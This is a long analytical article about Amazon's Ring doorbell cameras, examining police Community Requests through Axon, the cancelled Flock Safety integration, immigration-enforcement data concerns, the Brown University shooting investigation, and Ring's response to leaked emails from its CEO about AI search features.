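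Washington, DC has helped residents and businesses pay for 29,919 private cameras since 2016. The city's Office of Victim Services and Justice Grants lists eleven police requests for footage in its fiscal 2025 report on the program, and no arrests that the footage contributed to. The previous year, footage contributed to arrests that included some in four murder cases. Detectives also get video directly from camera owners, which the office can't count, so the true contribution is probably larger. Siminoff told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that more cameras might have solved the disappearance of Nancy Guthrie.

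Jack Harvey, a property crime investigator in Houston, told Farivar that so much footage leads nowhere because it typically shows a single stranger in a city of two and a half million people. The police have to identify the person, often by following them from one camera to the next. The College of Policing's *Cross-referencing digital evidence to identify offenders who have concealed identity* (2026) describes a British case in which a Ring doorbell filmed five burglars in masks or hoods. Northumbria Police identified offenders by comparing clothing in video from before, during and after the crime, along with social media.

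Software that recognized people across cameras could do much of this work quickly, and it would help more with Harvey's unknown person than a better motion alert would. It is also close to what Siminoff told Patel that Ring didn't need. The software alone would not bring Houston close to zero crime because, according to Harvey, his department already had "more solvable evidence than we have investigators".

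## The emails about police requests for video, and Ring's partnership with Axon

404 Media also obtained two emails that Siminoff wrote in September 2025, before Amazon announced Search Party. Both are about Community Requests, the tool local police use to ask Ring owners for video.

He wrote the first email on September 4. The Independent reports that he mused about how "public agencies" could use the tool, but quotes only those two words. Ring began rolling out Community Requests in the United States the same day (Ring, 2025), so the email was probably connected with the launch.

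The second email followed the killing of Charlie Kirk at a university campus later that month. Siminoff wrote that the case showed "how important the community request tool will be" once Ring had fully rolled it out. He wanted a "conduit" through which public agencies could work efficiently with Ring's customers, whom he calls neighbors. He included a link to an Instagram video in which a law enforcement officer says doorbell footage helped track the alleged killer. Siminoff was writing about the tool's future use, so police had presumably obtained this footage some other way. The case is therefore better evidence that doorbell video is useful to police than that they needed a new way to request it.

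Siminoff made the Kirk remark in a separate email from the October one. He mentioned the request tool, Community Requests, in the same sentence, and Engadget and The Daily Beast both treat the email as separate, with Engadget placing it before the October one. The Independent at first puts the remark in the October email and ties it to Search Party in its headline. The Daily Beast wrongly credits Flock Safety with helping to create Community Requests. Ring's partner was Axon, which makes Tasers and police evidence software, and Flock was supposed to join later.

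Ring's confirmation to Tuohy covered only the October email, but the company didn't dispute the other two when it replied to The Independent.

The September emails are in one respect more revealing than the October one, because they concern Community Requests, which was already a product and which police use to look for people. In the October email, Siminoff left the later uses of Search Party open.

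### How a request works

City and county police and fire departments can use Community Requests, and only for their own investigations. They need a verified Neighbors account and an account with Axon Evidence, a system for storing digital evidence. In *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform*, Raflik (2026) reported in August that a Wisconsin police department had joined Neighbors to keep residents informed, but joining does not by itself allow the department to request video.

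An officer writes the request in Axon Evidence. According to Ring's *Community Request*, a guide for agencies, it must include:

- the type of incident and some details about it
- the date and time period of the footage wanted
- a map of the area
- the investigator's contact information
- a unique investigation code

Moderators review each request before it appears. They don't allow posts about vague suspicious activity, and officers normally can't name victims. A description of a suspect has to fit a specific person, so race, height, age and sex are not enough without two distinctive features, such as clothing or a means of transport. The rule is sensible, but a dark hoodie and a bicycle would apparently satisfy it. Officers can't edit or delete a request after it is posted.

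The request then appears in the Neighbors feed under the agency's name. Ring users in the mapped area get a phone notification and an email. People in the area who don't own a Ring camera can also see the request, comment on it and contact the investigator. Anyone who sees it can share it with people elsewhere. Ring doesn't tell the agency how many cameras or users are in the area, who saw the request or who ignored it.

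An owner who wants to help taps a button to choose videos. Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* says owners can search their recordings by typing a description, such as "blue sedan" or "person with a package", then review the results and select what to send. Ring's text search uses AI, and Tuohy wrote that owners can use it to find almost anything in their own footage, including people. In February, pogueman described the process of responding to a request as "all manual", with no AI involved. He may have seen an earlier version, since Ring's guide for agencies mentions only looking through recordings from the requested period.

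If police ask for video and describe a suspect, an owner can type in the description and have AI search their recordings for a person who matches. Unlike Search Party, this search starts only when the owner runs it, and it covers only that owner's cameras. Still, Ring already offers most of what a neighborhood search for a person would need, as long as each owner searches their own recordings.

The videos an owner chooses go straight to Axon Evidence, where the requesting agency controls access to them. Ring also automatically gives the investigator the owner's home address and account email address, so owners stay anonymous only if they send nothing. They have 60 days to respond, and once they send a video, they cannot take it back or have it deleted.

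Ring stresses that every request is public and searchable. This lets people see what police have asked for, but Ring doesn't promise a similar public record of what video police received or whether it helped.

### The tool Ring closed in 2024

Until 2021, Ring offered police a similar service, which let them send private emails through Ring to owners near the scene of a crime. As with Community Requests, agencies couldn't see who had received or declined a request, according to Ring's *Fact Sheet Neighbors Public Safety Service* (2020).

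In 2021, Ring completed a two-year audit with the Policing Project at New York University's law school and replaced the private emails with public posts called Request for Assistance. GearBrain reported that these requests had to be narrow and include a case number. Consumer Reports' *Ring Ends Controversial 'Request for Assistance' Tool Used by the Police* counted more than 2,500 local law enforcement agencies among Ring's partners in April 2023. Pogue reports 2,000 local police departments for early 2026.

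Request for Assistance was therefore already voluntary, public and tied to a particular case. The main difference is that police received its videos through Neighbors, while Community Requests runs through Axon.

On January 24, 2024, Ring announced that it was ending the tool. Silicon UK reported that police could make no new requests from January 31 and that owners could answer existing ones until February 29. Kuhn (2024), in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post*, gave no reason for ending the tool. A Ring spokesperson told GeekWire that the company was "focusing our resources" on new products and features.

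Critics had for years wanted Ring to remove the tool. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Consumer Reports that letting police request footage from many people at once was "always dangerous" and had made racial profiling worse. Hadero (2024), in *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage*, described the closure as the latest of several restrictions that followed such complaints. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation hoped Ring would now stop passing on "casual and warrantless police requests".

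The criticism probably played a part, but Ring was also trying to become a different sort of company. In the post announcing the closure, Kuhn also introduced a selection of the most popular Ring videos and Ring Moments, a category for posts about things other than crime and safety. Hamren was in charge then. Ring announced its partnership with Axon in April 2025, the month Siminoff returned. Tuohy, in *Ring's Flock breakup doesn't fix its real problem*, also treats the end of the old tool as Hamren's decision and the new tool as Siminoff's. If she is right, Ring's restraint toward the police depended largely on who was running the company.

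After the tool closed, police could still go door to door and ask Ring users for footage, as Consumer Reports pointed out. Closing it therefore had a smaller effect than some coverage implied. GeekWire, for example, wrote that police would now need a warrant to request footage, except in an emergency.

### What Axon does

Siminoff told Pogue that in the first version of the service, Ring had to sign up police departments itself. He said Axon already works with them, so it can "guarantee the request" and allow Ring to step back. He called this "the church and state thing". WBUR (2025), citing Ring, reported that Axon reviews officers' requests and stores the footage. Ring also seems to check the wording of requests, because it tells agencies in its guide to contact the Neighbors moderation team about a rejected post.

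Siminoff says "no money trades hands" and calls the arrangement "a pro bono commitment". Axon still has a commercial reason to take part. Only agencies with an Axon Evidence account can send requests, so access to Ring's customers makes Axon's product more attractive to police. Axon advertises this access to agencies in *Building safer communities together* (2025), promising it will save them days of knocking on doors and reach residents who aren't home. It also promises a full chain of custody, which is the record prosecutors need in court to show who has handled a piece of evidence.

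Critics are more worried about Axon's other customers. Tuohy found in public records that Axon won more than 70 contracts, worth over $96 million in total, between 2003 and 2024 with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection. Ronald Vitiello, a former Axon executive, was once acting director of ICE and now advises Customs and Border Protection. Axon also markets Fusus to that agency. Fusus, which Axon bought in 2024, combines live data from cameras, drones and other sources. Tuohy argued that if Ring left Flock because of ties to ICE, it should leave Axon too.

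When Pogue asked about Ring's involvement with ICE, Siminoff answered "Zero", then said there was no connection or relationship and that Ring had never fed ICE any data. He also said no when asked about other federal agencies. Ring says federal agencies cannot use Community Requests to ask for footage.

These contracts are weak evidence that ICE can see Ring video, because buying Tasers or software from Axon doesn't give a federal agency access to a local police department's evidence. A better argument is that police departments could share the video themselves. Some have 287(g) agreements, under which local officers help enforce immigration law, and critics cite Flock as a precedent because ICE had obtained its license plate data through such departments. Tuohy doesn't cite a case of this happening with video from Community Requests. But Siminoff's denial covers only what Ring gives to ICE,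 not what a police department does with a video after receiving it, when the owner can no longer withdraw it.

If Ring's cameras were part of Fusus, police could watch their feeds live, which would be a larger problem. Ring describes no such connection, and the videos from Community Requests go to Axon Evidence. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, ask Ring owners for clips and also invite people to connect their cameras to Fusus with a small device, which gives officers access to the feed in a nearby emergency, according to the Providence Police Department's *Camera Integration*.

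### The Brown University shooting

Ring's main success story also comes from Providence. On December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine people at Brown University. According to Ring (2026), police put out a Community Request, and seven neighbors shared 168 videos within hours. Ring wrote that one video identified "a new key witness", who helped lead police to the suspect's vehicle and solve the case.

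The two figures come from Ring alone. They are believable, since they amount to 24 videos per person and the suspect had walked around the neighborhood for much of the afternoon. But police didn't rely on the tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they were still knocking on doors for video two days after the shooting.

The witness must be the man known as John, who posted on Reddit on Monday, December 15, that police should look into a gray Nissan with Florida plates. He had seen the suspect unlock the car, back away from it and lock it again. According to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026), the tip center heard about the post on December 16, and investigators then went back through their videos and found a Nissan. On December 17 the police released pictures of an unknown man who had encountered the suspect. John approached officers that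 evening and told them he was the man in the pictures and had written the post.

Ring may be right that a neighbor's video showed John. Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* reports that police found footage of the encounter while canvassing the area, but does not name the camera's owner. The encounter took place beside the Rhode Island Historical Society, and the timeline in AP (2025) suggests at least some of the footage came from the society's cameras.

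Ring's claim about the car is weaker. Because John had written about it on Reddit, police had his description of the car before they published his picture. Rhode Island's attorney general said the Reddit tip "blew this case right open". O'Brien (2025) wrote in *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* that John's interview revived a stalled investigation, and John recognized the car when detectives showed him images. A video that led police to John would therefore have helped them confirm a lead they already had.

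Flock's license plate readers had recorded the Nissan 14 times, which gave police the plate number and led them to a rental office in Boston. The office had a copy of the customer's license, in the name of Claudio Neves Valente. In CBS News' *Controversial technology helped investigators track gunman* (2025), the Providence police chief credits the plate readers with leading investigators to the rental company. None of these news accounts mentions a Community Request.

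Ring also wrote that the neighbors played a crucial role in "neutralizing the threat". Police found Neves Valente dead in a New Hampshire storage unit on December 18. According to O'Brien, he had probably killed himself days earlier, after also murdering a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on December 15. The videos may have helped identify him, but they did not stop him.

There is firmer evidence that a home camera made a smaller contribution. FBI investigators estimated the suspect's height at 5 feet 7 to 5 feet 9 by comparing him with a gate and other fixed objects in two images from what the police report calls a "ring camera video". The license at the rental office listed 5 feet 9. It is unclear from the report whether the owner sent the video through Community Requests. But the case shows that a federal agency can end up working with home video from a local investigation,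 even if only local agencies can send the request. Few people would object to that in a murder case, but critics worry that video could reach immigration enforcement the same way.

The investigation also suggests what a search for people could have added. Home cameras recorded the suspect repeatedly, but he wore a mask, which defeated facial recognition. Flock's chief executive told O'Brien that its cameras can't search for people. Detectives had to connect the videos themselves, by the man's clothes and distinctive walk. Re-identification software might have connected them sooner, and might also have picked out John. It couldn't have found the Nissan where John saw it, because trees hid the car from the cameras there.

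Community Requests also needs enough cameras to be useful. Siminoff told Pogue that it was unlikely to help in the search for Nancy Guthrie because the houses in her area are far apart and few cameras face the street.

### When Ring gives police video without the owner's consent

Owners can ignore a Community Request, but police can also ask Ring for video. Markey asked Amazon whether it shares biometric data from Ring doorbells with law enforcement, including Homeland Security. In its November reply, Amazon (2025) referred him to Ring's law enforcement guidelines.

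Under those guidelines, Ring does not hand over video in response to a subpoena but may for a valid search warrant. It objects to demands it considers too broad, such as one for the locations of all Ring devices in a city. Gizmodo reported that Ring received more than 2,000 government requests for information in the first half of 2023 and provided video in 40 percent of cases, or at least 800.

Federal law allows a company to disclose customers' communications and records to police without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay, as Vantine explains. The law doesn't require the company to disclose anything, so Ring decides whether to share video. In a letter to Markey dated July 1, 2022, Amazon said Ring had given police 11 videos this way so far that year, Fortune (2022) reported. The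 letter didn't identify the videos.

Siminoff described the exception to Pogue as "literally like a murderer in the house kind of thing". The legal standard is wider, covering serious injury as well as death, and the danger can be outside the owner's home. A Ring spokesperson gave The Verge kidnapping and attempted murder as examples in 2024, and said trained staff review each request. Guariglia doubted that the police and the company could be trusted to judge what counts as an emergency. Siminoff told Pogue that such cases are very rare but wouldn't give a number, which makes Guariglia's concern harder to assess. Owners who don't want to depend on Ring's judgment can turn on end-to-end encryption, which leaves the company with no viewable video to hand over.

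## The canceled integration with Flock Safety

On October 16, 2025, about two weeks after Siminoff's email to his staff, Ring (2025) announced that local police agencies would be able to send Community Requests through Flock Safety's software as well as through Axon. Ring expected this to happen "in the coming months" and planned to add other established providers later.

Flock, best known for license plate readers, is one of Axon's main rivals. According to *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the two companies worked together before falling out publicly in early 2025. Both now sell plate readers, cameras, drones and 911 services, and each hopes to supply the "operating system" of police departments. Ring could reach more departments by working with both.

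### The path a clip would have taken

Ring and Flock described most of the process in their announcements. A request and the resulting video would have traveled like this:

1. An officer would write the request in FlockOS or Flock Nova, Flock's software platforms for police. The software would send it to Ring, and it would appear on Neighbors for people in the area to read. Police would not learn who had received it.
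2. A camera owner who wanted to help would choose a clip. Until then, only the owner, people with shared access to the camera and, without end-to-end encryption, Ring would be able to view it.
3. The clip would go to Flock, which would package it for the agency, according to the joint press release from Flock Safety (2025). The companies didn't explain how long Flock would keep a copy or which of its employees could open it.
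4. Investigators at the requesting agency would view the clip in FlockOS or Nova, which would permanently log what they did there.
5. The agency could then give the clip to prosecutors, another police department or a federal agency. The owner would have no practical way to prevent this.

The integration differed from the existing process mainly in that Flock, not Axon, would handle the video. Flock promises that its employees look at customer data only for support or maintenance, in tightly controlled circumstances. But Stanley and Yu cite public records from Dunwoody, Georgia, indicating that employees regularly watched live video from Flock's cameras, including cameras at a Jewish community center's pool and gymnastics area. The records make Flock's promise less reassuring, though they don't show how it would have treated clips from Ring, since they concern Flock's own cameras.

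In a blog post about the deal, Flock Safety (2025) told Ring owners that "your personal information stays private". This was probably an overstatement, because clips sent through Axon come with the owner's home and email addresses, and Ring wrote that the process would be the same for its users under Flock.

### What Flock sells

A Flock plate reader photographs passing vehicles and records their plates and appearance, along with the time and place. Wyden (2025), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to Flock on the day of the Ring announcement that police can search these records by plate number, make, model or bumper sticker. He called Flock's surveillance camera network the largest in the country, with billions of vehicle scans a month. Flock counted 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses among its customers.

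Smalley reported in *Ring to partner with Flock, giving law enforcement easier access* that Flock Nova adds information from data brokers and public sources to the plate records. An investigator could therefore have used Nova to view a neighbor's clip of a passing car, find out where else the car had been and look up people connected with it. This ability would have made doorbell clips more useful to police and more worrying to anyone who drove past.

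Wyden wrote that three quarters of Flock's police customers had joined its National Lookup Tool by August 2025. The tool lets agencies search data from one another's cameras, but only if they share their own. A small town that buys a few cameras to find stolen cars can therefore end up supplying records to police across the country.

### How immigration agents obtained the data

Searches on behalf of ICE alarmed critics most. In 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* examined search logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run either to help federal agencies or for a possible immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock, but officers outside Danville had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT" in the search form.

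Some federal agencies also had their own access. Flock told Wyden's staff that during a trial in 2025, Customs and Border Protection had run about 200 searches, and Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE, about 175. The Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators had access too. Flock had assured police customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security. In August, its chief executive acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and announced that it had paused all federal trials.

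These trials were small and ended before Ring announced its deal. Searches by local police were harder to stop because officers used accounts that Flock had properly given them. According to Wyden, some local officers had shared their passwords with federal agents.

Abortion was a concern as well as immigration. A Texas police department had searched the network for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation later obtained records showing that the department had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors about charging her.

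On the day Ring announced the partnership, Wyden concluded that abuse of Flock's cameras was "inevitable" and advised communities to reconsider having them.

### Flock's reply

Flock's standard answer is that its customers own and control their data. In *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), Flock Safety answers "No" and writes that ICE has no direct access, that national and statewide searches exclude federal agencies, and that its software labels any request from a federal agency as federal. Police departments decide whom to share with and can change that decision later.

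This argument has some merit. Elected officials can tell their police not to help ICE, and a local department that wants to help could do so without Flock. According to Hansen-White (2025), Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, also told Wyden that credible allegations of abuse were statistically negligible. Stanley cites figures from Virginia suggesting that recorded immigration searches were a tiny share of the total, about 3,000 out of more than seven million in a year.

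But such figures count only searches where officers gave immigration as the reason. Wyden cited a set of 11.4 million searches. In more than 14 percent of them, or about 1.6 million, officers entered only the word "investigation" as the reason, with no case number. Flock's filters for immigration and abortion searches rely on the stated reason, so they wouldn't catch such a search if it was for either purpose. Flock has since made officers in California choose an offense type before searching, according to an email to police there from Flock Safety (2026). This should make the logs more informative, though an officer can still choose a misleading offense.

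Customers have also had less control than Flock's answer implies. Flock told Santa Cruz, California, that agencies outside the state had been able to search the city's data, which the city had not intended and which violated state law. The city council ended the contract. Stanley reported that the ACLU of Massachusetts had found that Flock's default contract gives the company a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" license to disclose an agency's data for investigations, even if the agency has restricted sharing. Boston's police had negotiated different terms.

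Even when customers have full control, the reply doesn't address the main objection. Flock Safety says that if a community chooses to work with a federal agency, the company "has no ability to change that decision". The ACLU of Maine argued that the issue had always been whether ICE had any access at all, not just direct access.

It isn't clear how much of this would have applied to Ring video. Ring and Flock described sending each clip to the agency that had asked for it, and neither suggested adding clips to the National Lookup Tool. ICE would have needed the local police to pass a clip on, as with one sent through Axon. The difference was that Flock's customers had a documented record of running searches for ICE.

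### The cancellation

Opposition to the deal had grown well before the Super Bowl. beSpacific's *Activists Say Ring Cameras Are Being Used by ICE* reports that in January 2026 the activist Guy Christensen told his 3.5 million TikTok followers to smash their Ring doorbells, saying Amazon had begun sharing their footage with ICE and Flock. His claim was wrong because the Flock integration wasn't running. In Tuohy's *Ring says it’s not giving ICE access to its cameras*, a Ring spokesperson said that Ring shared no video with ICE and that only the Axon connection was live. The article describes Ring as still exploring the integration with Flock.

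Ring and Flock canceled the integration on February 12, four days after the advertisement aired. 404 Media didn't publish the October email until six days later, so the leak can't have been the reason. Ring wrote that a "comprehensive review" had found the integration would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and called the cancellation a joint decision. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) says only that the decision would let both companies best serve their customers. In Gioino's *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (2026), a Flock spokesperson later gave the same explanation as Ring.

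Both companies said that the integration had never launched and that Flock had received no videos from Ring customers. This is credible, partly because Ring had already told Tuohy in January, before the cancellation, that the connection wasn't live.

Few people believed the explanation about time and resources. Tuohy replied "Sure" and thought Ring had obviously given in to public pressure. She cited the analytics firm Peakmetrics, which found that almost half of the social media and news reaction to the advertisement was negative. Some customers returned their Ring devices and got refunds, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*. Senator Markey's office (2026) credited the backlash and his years of oversight, while Fight for the Future's *Notorious Surveillance Company Amazon Cancels Ring-Flock Partnership* (2026) credited campaigners. Markey and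 the campaigners want to claim a victory, so their statements add little to the evidence from the timing.

The project's schedule also does little to support Ring's case. Ring launched Community Requests about five months after announcing the Axon partnership, and it gave up on Flock after four, so the integration wasn't late by that standard. But connecting to a second company's software may have been harder than Ring expected, and the January remark about exploring the integration suggests that the work wasn't far along.

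Public pressure probably determined at least the timing of the cancellation, and it may well have determined the decision itself. The stated reason could still be true, because a company is less willing to spend money on a difficult project once the project has become an embarrassment. Ring hinted at such a concern when it promised to check that future partnerships met its standards for "customer trust, safety, and privacy". Neither company said in its statement when the review began, and an internal record of that date would help settle the matter.

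### The confusion with Search Party

Because Ring dropped Flock in the same week as the uproar over the advertisement, many people assumed the advertisement was about Flock's technology. PR Daily's *The Scoop* described Search Party as Flock's own tool and wrote that it could assist police investigations. A photo caption in Gioino's article says Ring "removed the software from its cameras", although Flock's software had never been on them.

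Search Party is Ring's own feature and automatically searches video on a pet owner's behalf, whereas the Flock deal would have let police ask camera owners for video, which the owners would have selected themselves. Associated Press' *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) correctly reported that Search Party "was not related to Flock". Flock's spokesperson told Gioino that the company hadn't known the advertisement was coming.

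The quoted passage of Siminoff's October email doesn't mention Flock either. He wrote it about two weeks before the partnership became public, so he probably knew about the deal, but he was writing about what Ring could build on Search Party. The deal is closer to the subject of his September email, a conduit between public agencies and Ring's customers.

People also linked the advertisement to Flock's loss of business. Gioino reported that at least 30 cities had canceled their contracts since the start of 2025, and in her headline she presented them as joining Amazon. Five days after Ring's announcement, Fight for the Future had already counted more than two dozen cities that had canceled or switched off their cameras, so most had probably left before Amazon did. Flock was therefore an awkward partner for Ring even before the Super Bowl.

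### What changed

The cancellation stopped Community Requests from expanding to police departments that use Flock but not Axon Evidence. Tuohy wrote that the deal could have extended the tool to Flock's 5,000 agencies. The number of agencies added would have been smaller, because some departments use both companies. Police in Providence, for example, used both in the Brown University case.

Such departments can still compare a doorbell clip with Flock's plate records. They just have to receive the clip through Axon first.

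Nothing changed for camera owners, because the Flock integration had never been available. The Axon partnership continued, and Search Party stayed on by default. Markey called the decision "a good first step" and asked Amazon to remove facial recognition from its doorbells next. Fight for the Future named Axon among its next targets. Ring's support page for Community Requests still doesn't mention any of the other providers Ring had planned to add.

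## Ring's answer to the leaked emails

Ring answered the 404 Media story through a spokesperson and gave other outlets much the same statement. The spokesperson didn't dispute that Siminoff had written the emails, but explained how people should read them and described what Ring's features do. The description is mostly accurate, but it covers the features as they were in February 2026, and critics were more worried about what Siminoff wanted to build next.

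### The five claims

According to the spokesperson, Siminoff was making a general point about how "customer-controlled features" could together make communities safer in the long term. Siminoff did write in broad terms, but he didn't mention customer control in the published passage. He also singled out the technology behind Search Party, which the spokesperson avoided doing. "Long-term" also fits poorly with the 12 to 24 months he was forecasting in public that same October. The spokesperson never denied the main point of the story, that Siminoff saw this technology as a way to fight crime.

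Ring's second claim, quoted by TechRadar, was that "no single feature is designed to 'zero out crime'". This is probably true of the products Ring had at the time, but it doesn't contradict 404 Media, which had written that Search Party "or features like it" would be expanded. Several features could together serve the goal of zeroing out crime, and the spokesperson had just described technologies "working together". Ring added that tools like Search Party are "purpose-built for specific use cases", with lost pets as the example. That describes how Ring designs a tool, and Ring could still build another for a different use.

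Ring's third claim, that Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people", is the most substantial because it describes the present product and can be tested. Published accounts of how the feature works are consistent with the claim, and most critics object to what the feature could become. Markey (2026) went further in a letter to Jassy a week before the leak, writing that the technology "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans", but he offered no technical evidence that it would be as easy.

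Still, the claim covers Search Party but not Familiar Faces, which does use biometric data, as Amazon told Markey in November 2025. It also doesn't rule out searching for people without biometrics, for example by their clothing. The ACLU, quoted by Pogue, wondered whether Ring might one day search for people wearing T-shirts with certain political messages.

TechRepublic's *Amazon’s Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* reports that Amazon says it lacks the technical infrastructure to give police a list of every camera that has detected a particular person. If this is right, Ring couldn't have produced such a list even under a court order, though Amazon could still build the infrastructure.

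The fourth claim, in the version The Independent published, was that "sharing has always been the camera owner's choice". This is accurate for Search Party and Community Requests, the features the spokesperson was discussing, because neither sends anyone a clip until the owner picks one. It is not accurate for all Ring video, because Ring can give recordings to police under a warrant or in an emergency. The spokesperson did not address who decides what the software searches for.

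Finally, the spokesperson said that "Jamie writes these emails knowing they may be shared externally" and that people had passed on his notes before and would do so again. That is plausible for a company-wide email, although nobody outside Ring can check what Siminoff expected. It is less clear that the claim helps Ring. If he expected outsiders to read the email, he probably wasn't revealing a secret project, but he also had a reason to choose his words carefully. That makes it harder to excuse "zero out crime" as loose talk among colleagues.

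### Whether Ring ruled out a search for people

In the statement TechRadar quotes, Ring described what Search Party does now and promised nothing about later versions. By Tuohy's account, Ring also said that the feature can't currently search for people. Some coverage implied, without support from the quoted statement, that Ring had ruled out expanding the feature. Android Authority said in a subheading that, according to Ring, Search Party "isn't going to expand into human surveillance". TechRadar itself wrote that Ring was keen to stress that such features "aren't designed to be broadened to identify other subjects".

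Siminoff came closer to a denial in conversation. In November 2025 he told Patel that Ring was not building a system to identify suspects by face and alert the police. In February he told Pogue that Ring wasn't actively working on a search for missing people, and that it would first have to think about the "unintended consequences". But he had raised the idea himself and said it could make sense, so he was evidently willing to consider searches for people whose families wanted them found.

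Ring may have had a respectable reason for not promising more. If it permanently ruled out looking for people, it could never search for a lost child, a use many camera owners would probably welcome. But it could have made a narrower promise, such as never searching neighbors' cameras for a criminal suspect. Ring made no such promise in its statement, and neither did Siminoff when he spoke to Pogue.

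Ring's history is a good reason not to treat its silence as a denial. In 2019 Markey asked Amazon whether it planned to add facial recognition to Ring's products, and by his account the company declined to answer. Amazon announced Familiar Faces six years later. Markey wrote to Jassy again in October 2025 and called the earlier silence a "revealing omission". That is a little unfair, because Amazon may have had no such plan in 2019, but anyone who was reassured by the silence then turned out to be wrong.

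### What Siminoff conceded and defended

When the email leaked, Siminoff was already giving interviews to defend the Super Bowl advertisement. Holman (2026), who interviewed him for The New York Times, called these interviews an apology tour, "or maybe an explanation tour". Pogue met him on a Monday, apparently February 16, two days before 404 Media published the email, and Pogue's article doesn't mention the email. Siminoff was therefore defending Search Party and Ring in general when he answered Pogue, not explaining what he had told his staff.

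His main concession was about the neighborhood graphic, which he had told Pogue he would replace with a customer responding to an alert. He told The New York Times that the image might have "triggered" people and that Ring would put fewer maps in future advertisements. In *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions*, Tuohy (2026) replied that graphics weren't the problem. She worried about a large network of AI cameras that police might be able to use, and about a searchable record of people's movements.

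Tuohy is right that this was a concession about advertising. The map was one of the more informative parts of the commercial because it showed that a single post makes the software search many cameras. Siminoff would have preferred a scene from after the search, which would have reassured more viewers but shown them less about what their cameras were doing.

Pogue reports that Siminoff had no intention of shutting down Search Party or Community Requests. Siminoff told The New York Times that Ring would continue to develop Search Party and would extend it to cats next. He argued that without video, people might never have learned of some recent events, or might have told them differently. He said Ring's work was "not just like unfettered mass surveillance". He also believed that most people want more video in the world, even if they say otherwise.

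The popularity of video doorbells gives that last belief some support. But people who buy a camera for their own porch haven't necessarily agreed to let Ring search its footage for their neighbors, and their purchase doesn't give consent for people walking past.

Siminoff used the Nancy Guthrie case to argue for more cameras. Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of a television host, disappeared from her home near Tucson around the start of February. On March 3, Siminoff said he thought the case might have been solved if her home had had additional cameras (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*). He pointed out that her doorbell video appeared to be the best evidence the police had. He also said a video of a suspicious car two and a half miles away had come in through Ring's network.

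This is a reasonable argument for having video, and the car is a fair example of what extra cameras can add. But the doorbell had already recorded an armed man at the house, and because he was masked, nobody had publicly identified him a month later. More recordings of him in the mask might not have helped.

The case is also awkward for Ring. Guthrie had a Google Nest doorbell and no subscription to store its video, but Google's engineers recovered the footage anyway. According to Pogue, nobody could have recovered it from a Ring camera. Siminoff told him that Ring overwrites deleted videos instantly, which is good for privacy but would have left the investigators with less evidence.

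Tuohy wanted Siminoff to explain what limits he would set, and in particular whether he would rule out using Search Party to track people. He didn't give a definite answer in any of these interviews. Davia Temin, a corporate crisis strategist, was more impressed. She told Holman that a chief executive who wants to give consumers as much control as possible is "as healthy as it gets". This may be sound advice on handling a crisis, but it assumes that consumers really do have control.

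### Who controls the search

"It's your camera. It's your data. You're controlling it," Siminoff told Pogue, adding that "Ring's not doing this collectively across everything". The second remark is hard to reconcile with Search Party, which searches collectively before each owner decides whether to pass on a clip.

The main criticism of Ring's answer is that Ring is in control. Tuohy argued that the company showed this by turning Search Party on for everybody, and she added that nothing guarantees the current default settings will stay. Owners can change the settings, but Ring decides which ones exist and which apply to people who never look at them.

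Ring's best reply is that the automatic part of the search shares nothing with the neighbors. The software looks for a dog, and if it finds one, it alerts only people with access to that camera. Anyone who dislikes this can turn the feature off. This is a good answer for a dog search, because a camera owner who ignores the alert loses almost no privacy.

Ring's reply works less well if the search is for a person. The owner would still choose whether to share the clip, but the alert alone would tell them that a particular person had walked past their house, so that person would lose some privacy before anyone decided to share anything.

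Siminoff could also have defended the default more directly. A lost dog may pass only a few cameras, and if Ring had asked owners to switch Search Party on, many would never have got around to it. This is a strong practical argument, but it applies equally to searching for a missing person or a burglar, so it would hardly reassure critics.

Ring doesn't turn on every AI feature by default. Amazon told Markey that owners must choose to enable Familiar Faces, and that the app tells them the feature uses biometric data when they enable it. This is some evidence that the company sees a difference between looking for dogs and recognizing people. But the camera's owner still makes the choice for everyone the camera recognizes.

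The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out in November 2025 that Familiar Faces would scan everyone who approaches the camera, including postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies. It asked whether Ring would seek consent from people other than camera owners and, if not, how it would legally justify processing those people's biometric data. Ring (2025) referred EFF to its previous answer, in which it had written that it expects customers to follow the law and that the app reminds them they may need consent before identifying people.

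Ring leaves it to customers to ask people for permission to scan their faces. Few customers are likely to stop a delivery driver to ask, and a reminder in an app does not inform the driver.

Getting out of the system is also hard. Amazon wrote that people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the device's owner. Senator Markey objected that they would have to make a separate request at every home they visit. *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), from Markey's office, pointed out that this is worst for drivers, including those who deliver for Amazon. A driver would also have no way of knowing which houses on the route use the feature.

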